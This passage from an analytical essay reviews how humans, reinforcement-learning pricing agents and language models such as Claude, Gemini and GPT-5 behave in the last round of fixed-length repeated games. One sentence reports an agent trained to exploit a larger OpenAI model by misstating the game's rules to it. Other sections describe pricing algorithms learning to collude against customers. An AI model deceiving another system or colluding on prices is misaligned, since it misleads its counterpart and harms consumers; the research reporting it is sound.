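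Reuben and Suetens ran two control conditions to check whether asking people for plans changes how they play. In one, players knew before each round whether it was the last. In the other, they also moved in the ordinary way, with the second mover seeing the first mover's choice. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The main weakness is the small sample. Only thirty second movers took part in the main condition, so the 6 per cent for strong reciprocity represents about two people. Each pair also played only one game, averaging 2.7 rounds, and Reuben and Suetens suggest that experienced players might cooperate strategically more often.

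### Twenty days of play

The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most, too short to tell whether unravelling ever stops. Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts (2017) ran one that lasted twenty weekdays. As Embrey and colleagues describe it, 94 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played up to 400 ten-round games with randomly matched partners. The first defection moved earlier with experience, but by the end of the first week cooperation had mostly stabilised at a partial level. About 40 per cent of the players behaved as resilient cooperators, who never defected first even though this lost them a substantial amount of money.

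A group that large can stop the unravelling even if everyone else is self-interested. In a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that 40 per cent of partners never defect first and the other 60 per cent all plan to defect from the same round. A self-interested player can either defect one round earlier than that or wait until round 10.

| Others defect from | Undercut by one round | Wait until round 10 |
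|---|---|---|
| round 10 | **30** | 29.6 |
| round 9 | **28** | 27.8 |
| round 8 | 26 | **26.6** |

When the others defect from round 8, waiting earns 32 from a resilient partner and 23 from anyone else, for an average of 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 23 = 26.6. Undercutting earns 26 from everybody. Players therefore have no reason to defect before round 8, because they would give up too many good rounds with resilient partners. If only 9 per cent are resilient, the proportion in Bielefeld, undercutting earns more than waiting all the way back to round 1. In Selten and Stoecker's learning model, too, cooperation is certain to die out only if every player sometimes gives in to the pressure to defect earlier, which resilient cooperators don't do.

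Estimates of how common such people are differ a lot. Selten and Stoecker found 3 in 35, or 9 per cent. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, 14 per cent of plans called for cooperating with a cooperator both before and in the last round. Mao and colleagues' 40 per cent comes from the longest experiment, but people who come back online for twenty days may not be typical. Their players' partners also often defected first, whereas Reuben and Suetens measured what people chose when the partner was certain to cooperate.

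On these figures, between 60 and 90 per cent of people defect in a known last round, though some of them never cooperated at all. The remaining 10 to 40 per cent cooperate even when they can no longer gain from it. The view that last-round play reflects what players know explains why the same people cooperate less in the last round after they have played through a few endings.

It is much less clear that repeated play made the resilient cooperators resilient. In the five reanalysed experiments, last-round cooperation fell between the first game and the last in nine of the eleven cases, while round-1 cooperation rose in every game of eight rounds or more. By practising with partners who retaliate, people learned to cooperate at the start and defect at the end. The students in Bielefeld who cooperated to the end said they did so on principle, and they presumably held that principle before the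 experiment.

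## How reinforcement learners play the end of fixed-length games

With practice, people in short repeated games learn to cooperate at the start and defect at the end. Some reinforcement learners do the same. The clearest example comes from *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, in which Paul Friedrich, Barna Pásztor and Giorgia Ramponi trained pairs of sellers to set prices in a simulated market that closes after twenty steps. The sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other, though undercutting benefits their customers.

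### Two sellers and a closing date

The sellers stand for two airlines with seats on the same route. Each has 8,800 seats to sell over the twenty steps, and each seat costs it 1 to provide. At every step, both choose one of fifteen prices at the same moment, and a formula works out how many seats each one sells. At the competitive price of 1.693, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price of 1.925, the two earn the most between them. The formula gives roughly these profits for a single step (A's profit first):

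| | B charges 1.925 | B charges 1.693 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.925** | 337, 337 | 217, 410 |
| **A charges 1.693** | 410, 217 | 302, 302 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a strong temptation to undercut. The extra gain from undercutting is a little over 2 on the scale used for the Bielefeld experiment, where it was 1.7. By backward induction, both sellers should charge the competitive price in all twenty steps.

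Friedrich and his co-authors trained 100 pairs of sellers with each of two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each price and picks the price with the highest estimate, except that it sometimes chooses at random. The share of random choices fell from 100 per cent at the start of training to 1.5 per cent at the end. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each price directly. The sellers in a pair had separate networks, and each learned from its own profit. The DQN pairs trained for 50,000 episodes and the PPO pairs for 1,000.

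The researchers measured cooperation with a collusion index. At each step, a seller's profit gain is 0 if it earns the competitive profit and 1 if it earns the monopoly profit. They average this gain over the episode for each seller, and combine the two averages, Δ₁ and Δ₂, as

index = ((√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2)².

The index is lower when one seller profits at the other's expense. Gains of 0.1 and 0.1 produce an index of 0.1, while gains of 0 and 0.2 produce only 0.05. Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO pairs and 0.23 for DQN pairs, whereas backward induction predicts zero.

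Both kinds of pair competed at the start of training. A seller can't influence a partner that moves mostly at random, so its best reply is to charge a low price. Prices rose only once random moves became rarer and each seller could learn its partner's behaviour. Engineering choices could prevent this rise. PPO sellers that learned from many parallel episodes at once, a common way to speed up training, kept competing throughout.

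### How the episode ends

After training, the researchers had each pair play one more episode. The DQN sellers raised their prices together over the first steps, levelled off roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and undercut each other near the end. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the joint rise as a form of signalling, and the late cut as a sign that the sellers had learned that nobody can punish a late defection but had not worked back from there to the start of the episode.

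DQN sellers still undercut each other near the end in runs with no limit on seats, so the limited stock is not the cause. In those runs, they charged high prices from the first step and colluded more overall.

The PPO sellers, by contrast, started high and slowly undercut each other through the episode, but their prices were still at a collusive level when the market closed. They had the same reward as the DQN sellers and could see the same clock, so a known ending was not enough by itself to produce a late collapse. The difference may come from practice, since the DQN pairs went through fifty times as many final steps, but the study did not test this.

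In the last step, undercutting a rival who keeps to the monopoly price adds about 73 to a seller's profit, or 1 per cent of what it would earn over a whole episode at monopoly prices. Learners often miss gains much smaller than this. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a more modern algorithm in a pricing game with no last step. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments made it unprofitable to deviate for one period. Where punishments did not support the high prices, the profitable deviations that sellers missed were typically worth only hundredths of a per cent. A 1 per cent gain that is always available when the clock shows the last step should be much easier to find.

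### Whether the sellers were punishing each other

On the first view, trained agents cooperate because defection reduces their later reward. This view predicts a late price cut, but it also requires that the sellers kept prices high earlier because they expected retaliation. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN seller to cut its price at step 1 or step 9. The rival responded with a small cut, and both soon returned to their usual prices. The seller that deviated neither gained nor lost over the episode, and the other lost about 0.2 per cent of its profit.

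The researchers conclude that the sellers keep prices high through reward and punishment. But a punishment that leaves the deviator no worse off is a weak deterrent, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a more general problem with such tests. Earlier work found that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same sequence, in which the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable. Ruling this out would require checking every deviation a single seller could make, which is feasible with two prices but not with the fifteen that Friedrich's sellers had.

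Friedrich and colleagues also mapped how a DQN seller responds to each pair of previous prices at different points in the episode. In the middle, it tended to return to high prices after its own price cut and to undercut slightly after a rival's. Near the end, it punished a rival's cut more strongly and followed its own cut with another, as if it expected a price war. However, the researchers lowered the remaining stock along with the remaining time in these maps, so either could be causing the change.

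The learned cooperation may also be largely specific to the pair of agents that trained together. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes a test in which researchers gave trained pricing agents new partners and let them keep learning. The agents' profit gains fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered. These agents played an endless game, but the result is still a reason to be careful about calling such behaviour reciprocity. An agent with a general rule of cooperating with cooperators should have cooperated with another agent of the same kind from the start.

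### Longer episodes and a hidden clock

Longer episodes produced more collusion with both algorithms. People also cooperate more at the start of longer games, and Friedrich and colleagues give a similar reason for the algorithms' collusion, that a longer episode leaves more time to punish a deviation. With DQN, though, the two sellers' prices matched less reliably as episodes grew longer.

They also hid parts of the market from the sellers, with these effects on the collusion index:

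| What the sellers could observe | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, both stocks and the time step | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| All of these except the rival's stock | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| All of these except the time step | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The index fell slightly when the researchers hid the time step from the sellers. It should have risen if the clock's main effect were to teach sellers to defect late. The simplest explanation is that sellers could still estimate roughly how much time remained from their own stock, since a seller that sells about 400 seats a step has about 1,200 left before the last step. The researchers describe no run that hid both the time step and the seller's stock. They report no significant difference in behaviour when they hid the time step, but the index covers the whole episode, and they don't say whether these sellers still undercut near the end. The experiment therefore shows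 that collusion does not depend on an explicit clock, but it doesn't show whether late defection does.

### Language models trained on the prisoner's dilemma

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with rewards from ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and two bargaining games. They removed the dilemma's name and called its two moves A and B so that the models could not simply recall a familiar strategy.

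In the ordinary version of the training, each model played against a copy of itself and learned to increase its own total points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all scored above the mutual-defection level in the dilemma at first, but their scores then fell towards it. In a later check with ordinary reward training, the average settled at exactly 1.0 point per round, which means both players defected in every round and any tendency to cooperate that the models had learned from human writing had disappeared.

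Backward induction predicts constant defection in a ten-round game, but seeing it isn't evidence that the models used backward induction or that the ending mattered. Small networks trained by reward commonly end up defecting throughout in games without a last round too. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which fixed rules two learners can both settle on in an endless game if they take turns to learn and remember only the previous round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 and a discount factor above 1/2, both can settle on grim trigger or on constant defection, but not on tit-for-tat. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players would alternate between exploiting and being exploited, and either would earn more by cooperating again. A learner can therefore end up defecting throughout even where cooperation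 was also stable.

Round-by-round results from different stages of training could show which of the two routes led to defection. If defection had spread backward from the last round, it would have appeared first in round 10 and then in round 9. Piche and colleagues plot average reward, which falls in either case.

### Training that takes the partner into account

Piche and colleagues got agents to cooperate by adapting Advantage Alignment, an algorithm earlier researchers had developed for small networks. It is based on the assumption that the partner tends to choose the moves that are worth more to it, so an agent can influence the partner by changing what each move is worth.

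An agent's advantage in a round is how much better its return from that round onward is than the average at the same point in comparable games. Ordinary training strengthens moves in proportion to this number. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Writing A for the agent's own advantages and B for its partner's, the credit for the move in round t is

Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

The constant β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent has been doing better than average, the sum in brackets is positive and training strengthens moves that help the partner. If it has been doing worse, the sum is negative and training strengthens moves that hurt the partner. This teaches the agent to reward partners who have treated it well and punish those who have not. The algorithm needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent needs only its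 own observations.

In the dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with partners who always cooperate. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected. In one published game, an agent defected after its partner defected, then cooperated again once its partner did. Piche and colleagues report that two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and attribute the poor runs to a technical fault that corrupted the training updates and made the model's language drift. When β was set to zero and the rest of the method was unchanged, every run ended in defection.

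The formula gives a more mixed prediction for round 10. The researchers divided rewards by 5 and set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Against a cooperating partner, cooperating instead of defecting in round 10 lowers the agent's own advantage by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 0.6. Writing S for the sum in brackets, cooperation earns more credit roughly when

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × S > 0.4, that is, when S > 1.5.

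Early in training, when most games end in mutual defection, a pair that has cooperated for nine rounds is doing far better than average. S is then about 9, so training strongly favours cooperation even in the last round. Once nearly every game is cooperative, no game is much better than average, so S falls to around zero and the remaining training signal favours defecting in round 10. The method therefore helps establish last-round cooperation but does little to maintain it.

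### Whether these agents could see the end coming

In one of the bargaining games, the prompt describes the game as "multiple independent rounds" and gives no number. It is less clear what the prompt for the dilemma reveals about the length. In either case, the agents could have learned it, because every training game ended after the tenth round and each prompt included the earlier rounds, which an agent could count. The language models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested had no such training, so they could not have learned when their game would stop.

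The training signal also reflects the end of the game, because Piche and colleagues compute returns only up to round 10. The final-step argument predicts defection under this condition.

Their published averages limit how far this went. In self-play with Advantage Alignment, the agents earned 2.96 points per round in the dilemma, where unbroken cooperation earns 3. Nine rounds of cooperation followed by mutual defection would earn 2.8. Suppose that each agent defects in round 10 with probability d, independently of its partner, and cooperates otherwise. The average is then

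3 − (d + d²)/10,

which equals 2.96 when d is about 0.31. Since other mistakes also lower the average, the agents probably defected in fewer than a third of final rounds. So reciprocity learned from reward mostly lasted through the end of games that always ended at the same point.

That is some support for the view that learned cooperation persists, but an agent would produce the same result if it had never learned to count to ten or had rarely tried defecting in round 10.

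In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent, using ordinary reward, against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in a bargaining game where players first exchange messages about what the coins are worth to them. The new agent learned to cooperate, which they explain as the best response to a partner who plays something like tit-for-tat. But in a ten-round game, the best response to such a partner is to cooperate nine times and then take everything. The same training had taught another agent to exploit a much larger language model from OpenAI by misstating the rules of the game to it, so agents trained this way could learn to exploit a weakness when one existed. The study reports average rewards over the whole game, which would barely change if the agent took everything in the last round.

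### Fixed length against random length

Designers often worry that training on fixed-length games will destroy cooperation. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), a paper written for a competition on simulated climate negotiations, makes this argument and suggests randomizing the length. Piche and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no difference between training on fixed and random lengths for games meant to represent endless play with discounting.

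They don't say which games or training methods they compared, or what they measured. With ordinary reward training, the result is expected, because the agents end up defecting in every round and the ending has no cooperation to disrupt. The result would be more interesting with Advantage Alignment, but an average over the game might not reveal a change in one round. In the bargaining game over hats, books and balls, cooperative agents averaged 109.8 points per round and greedy ones 82.5, out of a maximum of about 128. Greed in the last round alone would lower the average by at most 4.5 points, and the standard deviation across training runs was 17.5.

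If the two kinds of training produce the same behaviour in round 10, the most likely reason is that the agents trained on fixed lengths were not using the round number. The footnote does not cover agents told which round is last, but it suggests that designers who switch to random lengths should check the final rounds directly, since overall scores may not change.

### Other agents in games that end

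Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed partners. The fixed partners cooperated with randomly drawn probabilities that depended on the previous round's outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from the partner's moves and adapt during the game. These agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers told the agents which kind of partner they had, or removed the fixed partners, the agents ended in mutual defection.

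Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and say this is enough for networks as small as theirs. This is reasonable because counting to 100 is hard for a small network and a gain in one round of a hundred is a weak signal. But these agents learn to find the best response to whatever partner they meet, and in round 100 the best response to any partner is to defect. Half of their training partners could not have learned to defect first. A larger network that kept track of the round should therefore learn last-round defection sooner with these partners than if it trained only against other learners. The main experiments don't announce the final round or examine how agents play it.

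*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) reports a last-step effect in a different game. Moving first can be a large advantage, and a trained mediator chooses the first mover, or leader, at each step. The mediator can favour players according to how they have behaved, so a leader that acts fairly now may lead again later. In a four-step version of Chicken, a game in which the first mover can claim the larger payoff, Q-learning agents took the fair action in every step except the last. When the researchers added a further stage at the end of the game, the agents acted fairly in that step too. Like the security deposit, the extra stage gives the last move a consequence.

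Like the DQN sellers, these agents show that ordinary training can produce late defection without anyone telling the agents to expect it. In both cases, the researchers trained and tested the agents on games of the same length. No published experiment seems to have trained agents to reciprocate in repeated dilemmas and then, as a new condition, told them which round was the last. Affonso's models had not trained on the game, and the agents in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* seem to have kept what they learned as text in their prompts, with no change to their weights.

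Piche and colleagues have released their code, and each run on the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on a single graphics processor. Somebody could pair their reciprocating agents with a scripted tit-for-tat partner and, in half of the games, state in the prompt that round 10 is the last.

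## How language models play when told which round is last

Unlike a pricing algorithm, a language model can read an announcement, so researchers can tell it which round is last without retraining it. They have done this with more than thirty models. None of these models learned to reciprocate from the payoffs of a repeated game, so their play reflects what they learned from human writing and their developers' fine-tuning.

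*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) showed that social preferences can appear in a language model's play. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and several contemporary models play one another for ten rounds. According to *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 played much like grim trigger in that study unless the prompt warned that its partner could make mistakes.

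### Twenty-five models, ten rounds

Affonso modelled his prompts on Akata's, which number each round, as in "round 1 of 10", so a model doesn't have to count. His final-round analysis covers 7,668 games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed programs, five times per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the programs, once each.

The paper prints round-by-round cooperation rates for nine of the 25 models. The games column comes from its table of overall cooperation rates.

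| Model | Released | Games | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 90 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 71 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 87 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 61 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
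| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 56 | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 68 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 616 | 12.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | August 2025 | 378 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The frontier models' figures are imprecise because the samples are small. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 final rounds (95 per cent confidence interval about 45 to 68 per cent). Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of 61, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent. One of Affonso's notes lists only 7 to 20 games per model, but 25 models playing so few games could not produce 7,668 games, so I have used the larger counts.

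Affonso sorts the models into three types. A "terminal cooperator" cooperates in more than half of final rounds. A "strategic exploiter" cooperates in more than half of ninth rounds and in fewer than a tenth of final ones. An "unconditional defector" cooperates less than 20 per cent of the time in every round.

Three of the nine models fit none of these types. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47.1 per cent in round 9 to 1.5 per cent in round 10, but it misses the "exploiter" type because its round 9 rate is 3 points too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 30 per cent to zero, and its round 9 rate was also too low. Sonnet 4.5 halved its cooperation in the last round, so it falls between the types. Affonso also calls Claude Haiku 4.5 (with reasoning on) a terminal cooperator, but says its cooperation declines in round 10. The types are based on cut-offs on a continuous scale, so they make the models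 look more different in kind than they are.

GPT-5 Nano defected in nearly every first round, before any partner had done anything, so it had no cooperation to abandon in the last round.

### Whether Claude cooperates for its own sake

The label "terminal cooperator" fits Affonso's suggestion that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. How strongly their 57 per cent cooperation rate in the final round supports this depends on what their partners did.

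The frontier models played the prisoner's dilemma against 13 programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation, constant defection and random play. A perfect tit-for-tat player that ignored the ending would cooperate with about 88 per cent of these programs in round 9 and with 65 to 73 per cent in round 10, depending on how one of the programs opens. The rate drops because two or three programs fall into a cycle of retaliation with tit-for-tat and happen to defect in round 9, which tit-for-tat copies in round 10.

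A model could therefore show an endgame effect of 15 points or more without responding to the ending, and even a model that always reciprocated could not reach 100 per cent cooperation in round 10. Many of Opus 4.6's 31 final-round defections were probably retaliation, since it cooperated after only 8 of 179 defections by a partner.

The match with tit-for-tat is imperfect, though. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 79 per cent in round 5 to 56 per cent in round 9, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated equally often in both. Opus defected in about 34 of the 469 cases where its partner had just cooperated, and a program like grim trigger never cooperates again after a single defection, so a few early lapses could account for the whole decline. Alternatively, Opus might have started to defect as the end came nearer, which would be a mild form of unravelling. Affonso pools these cases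 across rounds, so the two explanations can't be separated.

The clearest evidence comes from games against a program that never defects. Affonso reports that the frontier Claude models cooperated with it in every round of the standard dilemma, including the last. Each model played the program only once, but provocation can't explain the result, which suggests that these models cooperate with a cooperative partner in a round they have been told is the last.

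It is harder to say why, and Affonso's caveat about backward induction still stands. He has no games with a hidden ending for comparison, and he did not ask the models which move would earn more in round 10. His prompts list the payoffs but do not tell the models to try to earn points, so a model that gives up 2 points has not sacrificed much. He planned to vary the model's stated goal but did not do so on any scale.

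The comparison with people also overstates how much more Claude cooperates. Affonso compares Claude's 57 per cent with the human rate of 10 to 20 per cent, which understates how many people are willing to cooperate in a last round. None of Claude's fixed partners reacted to the ending, so a closer comparison is with the second movers in the Tilburg experiment. In the last round, 21 per cent of their plans called for cooperating with a cooperator, which is still far below Claude's rate.

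The final-round figures pool ten "cooperation games", only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. The others are three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a crowded bar. In the bar game, going out pays only if fewer than 60 per cent of players go, so neither choice is always better and there is no simple theoretical prediction for the last round. Affonso's methods also give this game twenty rounds, so if it is in the pool, its tenth round is not its last. The total of 7,668 matches the number of trials in all ten games, which suggests that it is included.

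The four dilemmas also differ in their payoffs. In the version with the strongest temptation, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 points. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

If each frontier model played against all 13 programs in every dilemma and three programs in every other game, about three quarters of its games would be dilemmas. Including the other games therefore makes Affonso's figures harder to interpret, but they still have some value.

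### Whether Gemini is a strategic exploiter

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 ninth rounds and in none of the 61 final rounds. The mix of partners can't explain this drop, because a player that ignored the ending and only reciprocated would have cooperated with most of the same programs in the final round. The programs don't respond to the announcement of which round is last, so the drop must come from the model's response to it.

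Affonso compares this to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. The play fits that account, but it fits a simpler one equally well. A fixed program has no beliefs to manipulate, and the best reply to a reciprocator is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. A language model could arrive at this by choosing, in each round, whichever move would score more over the remaining rounds. The word "exploiter" implies that Gemini intended the betrayal from the start, but we can observe only the defection itself.

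Gemini's reputation for being less reciprocal than Claude is also partly due to the last round. Affonso calculates that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, against 92.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. But his calculation includes round 10, in which Gemini always defected. Without that round, Gemini's rate rises to roughly 87 per cent, assuming that its partners cooperated in round 9 about as often as in other rounds. The two models therefore reciprocated at quite similar rates in the first nine rounds.

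### At least ten rounds or exactly ten

Affonso did not test a hidden ending, but Pal and colleagues did. They had five models play each other and themselves in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma. The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). In one condition they told the models that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", and in the other that it would last 10 rounds, with everything else the same.

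When told that a game would last "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, four of them still did, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last round of every game.

This comparison is close to ideal for GPT-5, which played the same game against the same cooperative partners both times. Changing two words moved it from always cooperating in round 10 to never cooperating. Pal and colleagues count its nine rounds of cooperation as a failure of backward induction, but GPT-5 scored more by cooperating that long. It earned 32 points against each of the other four models and 28 against its copy, 156 in all. If it had defected from round 9, it would have earned 30 in each game, or 150 in all. The other four models earned 147 each.

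The evidence comes from very few games. Each condition has 15 pairings among five models, and each model makes six final-round choices, two of them against itself. Every game in the exactly-ten condition reached round 10 after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and the prompt did not identify the partner, so each model received exactly the same text all six times. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, so the six choices are in effect one observation per model.

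In another part of the study, the researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in each situation in games of unspecified length, then added a single sentence to the prompt. When that sentence was "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude never opened with cooperation, and Claude never cooperated even after a round of mutual cooperation. GPT-5 and Llama opened with cooperation all 50 times and continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

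GPT-5 cooperated when told to maximise its points in a game that might continue, where cooperation can earn more, and defected in a known last round, where it can't. The other three models seem to have taken the instruction as a cue to be selfish, even where selfishness was probably a mistake. If the prompt for the known ending had included that instruction, they would probably have defected in round 10 too, but that would not have been an endgame effect.

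### Why the two studies disagree

Cooperation collapses in the last round when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 play Affonso's games, but not when Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o play Pal and colleagues' games. Differences between model versions could explain this contrast. However, Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, behaves so differently in them that the methods must matter as well.

In Affonso's games, Llama cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after its partner defected. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, Llama cooperated in every round.

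Several differences could account for this. Affonso ran every model at temperature 1, which makes answers vary, while Pal and colleagues ran Llama at temperature 0. Affonso's partners included programs that defect at random or by a fixed rule, and his figures combine results from ten kinds of game. His option labels may also have confused weaker models. According to his notes, the letter standing for cooperation might change from one round to the next. If the history in the prompt kept the old letters, a model trying to copy its partner's last move would sometimes do the opposite. The frontier models reciprocate too consistently for this to have affected them much, but it could have disrupted Llama's play.

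Pal and colleagues also told every model to answer with one letter and no explanation. GPT-5 could still work the problem out before replying because its hidden reasoning was set to high, while GPT-4o and Llama had no hidden reasoning stage. Only GPT-5 defected. Its reasoning may be why, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it cooperated to the end.

### Other games with a known end

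The Qwen 2.5 models that mostly ignored Teo's announced last round date from September 2024 and have up to 32 billion parameters. The rest of his data suggest that they lacked most of what last-round defection requires. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in human groups playing the same public goods game, but rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round in the models, depending on size. Larger models reciprocated more. When the others' average contribution rose by one token, the model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its own by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, while the largest raised its own by roughly half a token or more. The largest model was more generous in games that might continue, but only after instruction tuning (training to follow requests), and not in its raw version, which had only learned to continue text.

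The model learned to match its partners' moves at a scale where it did not yet play the last round differently.

A frontier model did respond to the last round in a more complex game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, copies of Google's Gemini Pro, apparently version 3.1 from February 2026, play two firms that choose how much to produce. The price falls as their combined output rises. If each firm makes 3.75 units, each earns 28.1. At equilibrium, each makes 5 units and earns 25. A firm that makes 5.625 units while its rival stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the rival with 21.1, so the game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

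The firms reached 3.75 units after a few rounds of mutual concessions. In the endgame run, one of them raised its output to 4.5 in round 9. In the final round a firm produced 5.25 units, which the paper calls an exact best response. That is the best reply to 4.5 units, since (15 − 4.5)/2 = 5.25, so the model seems to have reasoned only one step ahead, assuming that its rival would repeat its last move. A rival that also anticipated the final round would have produced more.

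The paper estimates from each choice how much weight an agent gives to its rival's profit, with 1 meaning full cooperation. It then proposes a formula in which this weight shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, the weight under this formula is at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the paper's estimates for those rounds are 1 and 0.6, and its estimate for the final round is zero. By these estimates, the agents cooperated fully until late in the game and then stopped abruptly, as GPT-5 did. They were also told to maximise their total profit, which may be why they defected in the final round.

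In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had language models play a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese, and told them it would last ten rounds. They report that players defected more near the end, consistently across models and languages. Their two-player games used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku (late 2024) and Mistral Large (2024).

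They also varied the gain from defecting in the last round by changing the multiplier on contributions. A player who contributes 10 points gets back a third of the multiplied amount, so contributing lowers that player's payoff by 6.33 points at a multiplier of 1.1, 3.33 at 2.0 and 0.33 at 2.9. At the highest multiplier, three contributors earn 19 points each per round, so defecting in the last round adds less than 0.2 per cent to a player's total. A model that responds to incentives should defect much more readily at 1.1 than at 2.9, whereas one that associates the last round with defection should defect at every multiplier.

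Their two-player results need more caution. In the payoff table for the main version, Option A is the cooperative move, because each player gets 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B, but the text labels A as defection. If the coding followed the text, the results for those games are reversed. The three-player game doesn't have this problem, since its moves are called Contribute and Keep.

### What models write before the last move

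Affonso collected the text that models produced along with their choices. The Gemini 3 models often used words like "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. Claude models kept mentioning fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. He takes this as support for the idea that Gemini builds a reputation and then exploits it, while Claude values cooperation itself.

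The word counts support a weaker conclusion. The prompts used neutral letters for the moves, so a model that writes "defect" has recognised the game and may be able to draw on the usual advice about it. But a model that chooses to defect will naturally write "defect" when explaining its choice, so the word adds little information beyond the move itself. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro used "trust" about equally often, at 3.9 and 3.8 times per thousand words, though they treat the last round in opposite ways. Their use of "fairness" does differ, at 4.7 against 1.4. These counts cover all rounds and many games, so they reflect each model's general style of explanation.

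Affonso's published example of Claude's reasoning also makes the model look more forgiving than it usually was. In it, Opus 4.6 cooperates in round 7 with a partner that has just defected twice, reasoning that cooperation benefits both in the long run. Opus did this in about one case in 22.

For three of the models, the reasoning modes also produced longer private traces. Affonso stored these traces but left them out of his main analysis of wording. They are the material most likely to show whether a model reasons through the last round, but they have not yet been examined for that.

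*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports that Gemini explicitly calculated the remaining rounds in its reasoning, and that agents dropped punishment in the last round because it could no longer affect anything. The paper builds these observations into its formulas. However, the only reasoning trace it prints at length comes from round 3, where an agent decides to keep its bid low to encourage its rival. The prompt in that game told agents to signal cooperation, match a cooperative rival and punish an exploitative one, so some of the reasoning repeats the instructions. None of the instructions concerned the last round, so the agents' best response in that round is more informative than their earlier cooperation.

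I know of no study that measures a model's internal activity in a round it has been told is the last. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows representations through repeated games, but its prompts don't say when the game ends. Researchers could use Pal and colleagues' two prompts to compare a model's activity in round 10 when it is told there are "at least 10 rounds" and when it is told there are exactly 10, and check whether the models that cooperate in both cases represent the ending at all. If Claude's activity changed but its move did not, inattention would be a poor explanation for its cooperation.

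### Does capability predict last-round defection?

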